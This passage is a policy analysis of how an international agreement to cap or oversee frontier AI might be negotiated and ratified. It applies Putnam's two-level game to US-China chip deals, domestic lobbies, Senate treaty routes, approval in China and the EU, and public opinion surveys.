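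Britain will provide a better test in 2027, when it will use its presidency of the G20 to seek a Manchester Compact on AI. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan for the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

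Two of those four should be easy. The United States and China already say that humans should stay in control of at least some decisions, and nobody opposes beneficial use. Disclosure is harder because, although the two countries have a private channel for incidents, telling the 19 other members about a dangerous model could embarrass a company or help a rival. Independent checks would be the hardest, because outsiders would have to examine systems that both governments regard as strategic assets.

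The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will face pressure to drop the difficult parts or make them voluntary. It could instead take them to a smaller group. Ten countries agreeing to let outside experts test their companies' models would be stronger evidence than 20 endorsing human control, particularly if the United States were one of the ten. Britain could also improve its offer, for example by giving members access to the findings of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release. Countries that stayed out would miss that benefit.

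## Winners and losers at home, and ratification

Burnham can ask the other G20 leaders for independent checks on AI companies, but any leader who agrees still has to get the promise approved at home. A deal can benefit a country as a whole and still fail if the people who would lose from it can block it. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments on one level and with legislators, companies, voters and generals at home on the other. The agreements that could win approval at home make up a country's win-set, and two governments can conclude a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

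Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a compute cap and only have to decide how many advanced chips American companies may sell to China each year in return. China's leaders would refuse anything below 300,000. The most the United States can offer depends on who has to approve the deal.

| Who has to approve in the United States | Most chips they would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
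| The president alone | 600,000 | A deal at 300,000 to 600,000 |
| 60 senators | 400,000 | A deal at 300,000 to 400,000 |
| 67 senators | 200,000 | No deal |

If approval takes 67 senators, no number satisfies both sides, even if selling 350,000 chips would leave both countries better off.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If 60 senators have to approve, the president can truthfully say that 400,000 chips is the limit, and China cannot hold out for more. Putnam argues that dictators find it harder to use this excuse, because nobody believes that their parliaments would stop them. But an American president might sign in good faith and then lose the vote, so China might wait for the vote before giving anything up.

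Foreign demands can help one side of an argument at home. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. Some people in each government already wanted the measure their country promised but could not get it through without foreign pressure. American officials who favour limits on AI might likewise find them easier to pass if China made them a condition of accepting the same limits.

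### Who gains and loses inside the leading states

Suppose a cap is worth $100 a year to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 billion in total, and costs five companies $4 billion each. The country gains $14 billion. But each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying against the cap, while few people would write to their senator over $100.

The effects in the table are judgements about a cap on training that leaves today's AI in use.

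| Group | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Lose sales of stronger models, but fewer rivals can overtake them | Lose the chance to overtake, but their shortage of chips matters less |
| Chip makers | Lose orders, though a deal might let them sell more to China | Lose orders, and face American competition if the deal brings in foreign chips |
| Cloud companies | Lose training business, but may gain customers who do not want inspectors in their own buildings | The same, with more worry about what inspectors see |
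| Investors | Lose money on shares priced for much better AI | Lose money on half-finished data centres, some of them public money |
| Workers | Keep some jobs for longer, except those who build data centres | Keep some jobs for longer, but get less help from automation |
| Armed forces | Lose some future weapons and tools, as does their main rival | The same, and inspectors may learn their secrets |

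American chip makers and AI developers could want different deals. Nvidia would benefit if the United States gave China chips in exchange for a deal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the government to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Keeping the controls would remove the only thing the United States had to offer in the example above. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Huawei might prefer a deal without American chips, because they would compete with its own.

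Investors have already reacted to the prospect of stricter rules at home. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections. Other news may have contributed, but a fall of that size would worry any senator whose voters have their pensions invested in those shares.

The companies are also divided internally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees like these could testify persuasively for a treaty, since many of them would lose money from it.

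### Why a leading company might ask for limits

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

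David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues that the plan imposes fixed costs, which large companies can afford and small ones can't. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take 0.2 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, and all of it if it were $100 million.

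A leading company could also gain from a cap that costs everyone the same. Suppose it has an even chance of staying ahead and earning 100 a year or being overtaken by a rival and earning 20, which averages 60. If a cap shrank the market but kept every rival behind, the company might earn a guaranteed 70, so it would prefer the cap. It would want the cap to bind Chinese companies too, because otherwise one of them could overtake it.

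*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want rules that hold back competitors, but a stronger reason to oppose a strict cap, which would put most of that market out of reach. Its proposals fit both motives. They stop well short of a cap, but the waiting period would slow the leader, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by six weeks.

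Legislators can address much of Sacks's objection without settling what Amodei's motives are. They can apply the rules only to the most capable models, which start-ups seldom train. But people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards, so exempting all smaller models would leave some of the danger.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability might make American companies more careful, but it would be of little use in a treaty. China could not check a promise that American courts would award damages after an accident, and nobody could sue after a big enough catastrophe.

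A strict domestic law could lead companies to support a treaty. If American companies had to delay each new model by 60 to 90 days and Chinese companies did not, each delay could use up two or three months of the Americans' lead of about seven months. The American companies would then want China to accept the same rule. The American CFC industry's lobby group similarly came out in favour of international limits in 1986, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone.

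### Approval in the United States

American law offers several ways to make an international commitment, which Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, sets out. The number of Republicans each one needs follows from the midterms. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, counting two independents, and about 259 of the 435 seats in the House, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

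| Route | Who has to approve | Republican senators needed if all 56 agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | 11 | 34 senators can block it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | 4 | It needs the House too |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | None | The president must already have the legal power |
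| Non-binding instrument | The president | None | It creates no legal obligation |

Whether an agreement goes to the Senate as a treaty or to both houses of Congress as ordinary legislation can decide whether it is approved. The Senate passed the law for the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38 in 1993, short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Congress also approved the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers, part of SALT I, by a joint resolution of both houses. The Law of the Sea Convention went to the Senate as a treaty in 1994 but was not approved, which Hathaway (2008) attributes to a small but determined opposition.

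A president would struggle to impose a compute cap alone. A federal law on arms control requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and opponents would argue that this includes limits on frontier AI. The government used export controls to suspend foreign access to Anthropic's models, but those controls do not obviously let it stop an American company from training a model in the United States. Mulligan explains that many agreements need a further law from Congress before American courts can enforce them. A treaty that capped training might therefore need the votes of 67 senators and then a majority in both houses.

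The Senate can also attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Senators might insist, for example, that inspectors stay out of any data centre used by the Pentagon. If the condition changed what the United States had promised, China would also have to accept it.

Presidents sometimes win Senate votes for a treaty by promising spending at home. To get the New START nuclear treaty through the Senate in 2010, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. For an AI cap, a president might offer more money for cyberdefence or compensation for chip makers. Such payments make the agreement more expensive, but they may cost less than the concessions China would want.

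The midterms made a domestic AI law more likely. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Legislators have less reason to fear the AI industry because its campaign group, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Congress will also investigate AI companies more closely, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and hearings could give senators better evidence of the danger.

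The elections did much less to improve the chances of a treaty. Only the president can negotiate one, and Trump, who opposes international control of AI, stays in office until January 2029. The company heads who want limits may not help much either, since *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes today's AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington.

Voters may also slow AI without getting anything from China in return. In November they passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, and Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned American expansion. If that happened, the United States would lose less by accepting a cap, but its negotiators would also have less to offer China in a deal.

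### Approval in China and the European Union

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, ratifies important treaties. The committee has about 170 members and normally approves what the Communist Party's leaders have already decided. The real negotiation happens earlier, among the party's leaders, the ministries and the armed forces. Xi Jinping heads both the party and the armed forces.

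Xi needs officials who will carry out the agreement, though he doesn't have to win over any equivalent of the 11 Republicans. The security services would probably resist foreign inspectors, and local governments that have paid for data centres would want to use them. Huawei and the ministries that back it could argue that China should finish building its own chip industry before accepting any limit. Outsiders seldom see these arguments, so American negotiators can't easily tell whether a Chinese refusal is final. China can also leave a treaty unratified indefinitely. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

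In the European Union, approval usually takes these steps:

1. The Council, which represents the member governments, authorises negotiations, and the Commission normally conducts them.
2. The Council decides whether to sign. On most subjects this takes 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population.
3. The European Parliament votes on whether to consent, if the agreement covers matters on which it makes law.
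4. The Council concludes the agreement, which binds the EU.
5. If the agreement also covers powers that belong to the member states, all 27 normally have to ratify it as well.

Common safety standards could probably follow the first four steps, because the EU already has its own AI Act. A compute cap with inspections would probably need all five, because it would touch on national security, which EU law leaves to the member states. The Dutch parliament would then have to weigh ASML's lost orders, and the French parliament the effects on France's AI companies and army. The EU's trade agreement with Canada shows how slow this can be. One Belgian region held up the signing in 2016, and several member states still had not ratified the agreement in 2025.

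Public anger can also defeat an agreement in Europe. The EU and 22 of its members signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012. After street protests over internet freedom, the European Parliament rejected it that July by 478 votes to 39.

### What the public would support

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

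People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They preferred international rules to national ones by only about 3 points. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Public support for international rules is therefore weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most to a cap. People with high incomes, good educations and senior jobs put less weight on safety than others, and most legislators fit this description.

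Occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation, so workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI may not form a distinct group that campaigns for a cap.

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (josefely 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). But the question did not mention China, and somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast might still oppose the US slowing down alone. Hashim judges that AI decided few votes in November outside some local races and ballot measures, so a senator could probably vote against a cap without losing their seat.

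It would be harder to win support for a cap that appeared to weaken the armed forces. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, Americans rated military uses of AI at an average of 4.88 on a scale where 7 meant completely appropriate. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to picking possible targets for air strikes.

None of these surveys tested how support changes with the cost of an agreement or with who else joins. The closest evidence is about climate change. In a 2013 experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found more support for climate agreements that cost less, included more countries and imposed a small penalty for breaking the rules. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer concluded from experiments in the United States and China in 2019 that other countries' broken promises were unlikely to undermine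 public support for the Paris Agreement.

People may be less forgiving about AI, because a rival that cheats on a cap could gain a military advantage as well as free-ride. A survey could test this by asking Americans whether they would support a cap that cost their household $10 or $50 a month, with or without China as a member, and with or without inspectors in American data centres. The same survey would be harder to run in China, and its results harder to trust, but senators would learn from the American results alone which terms their voters might accept.
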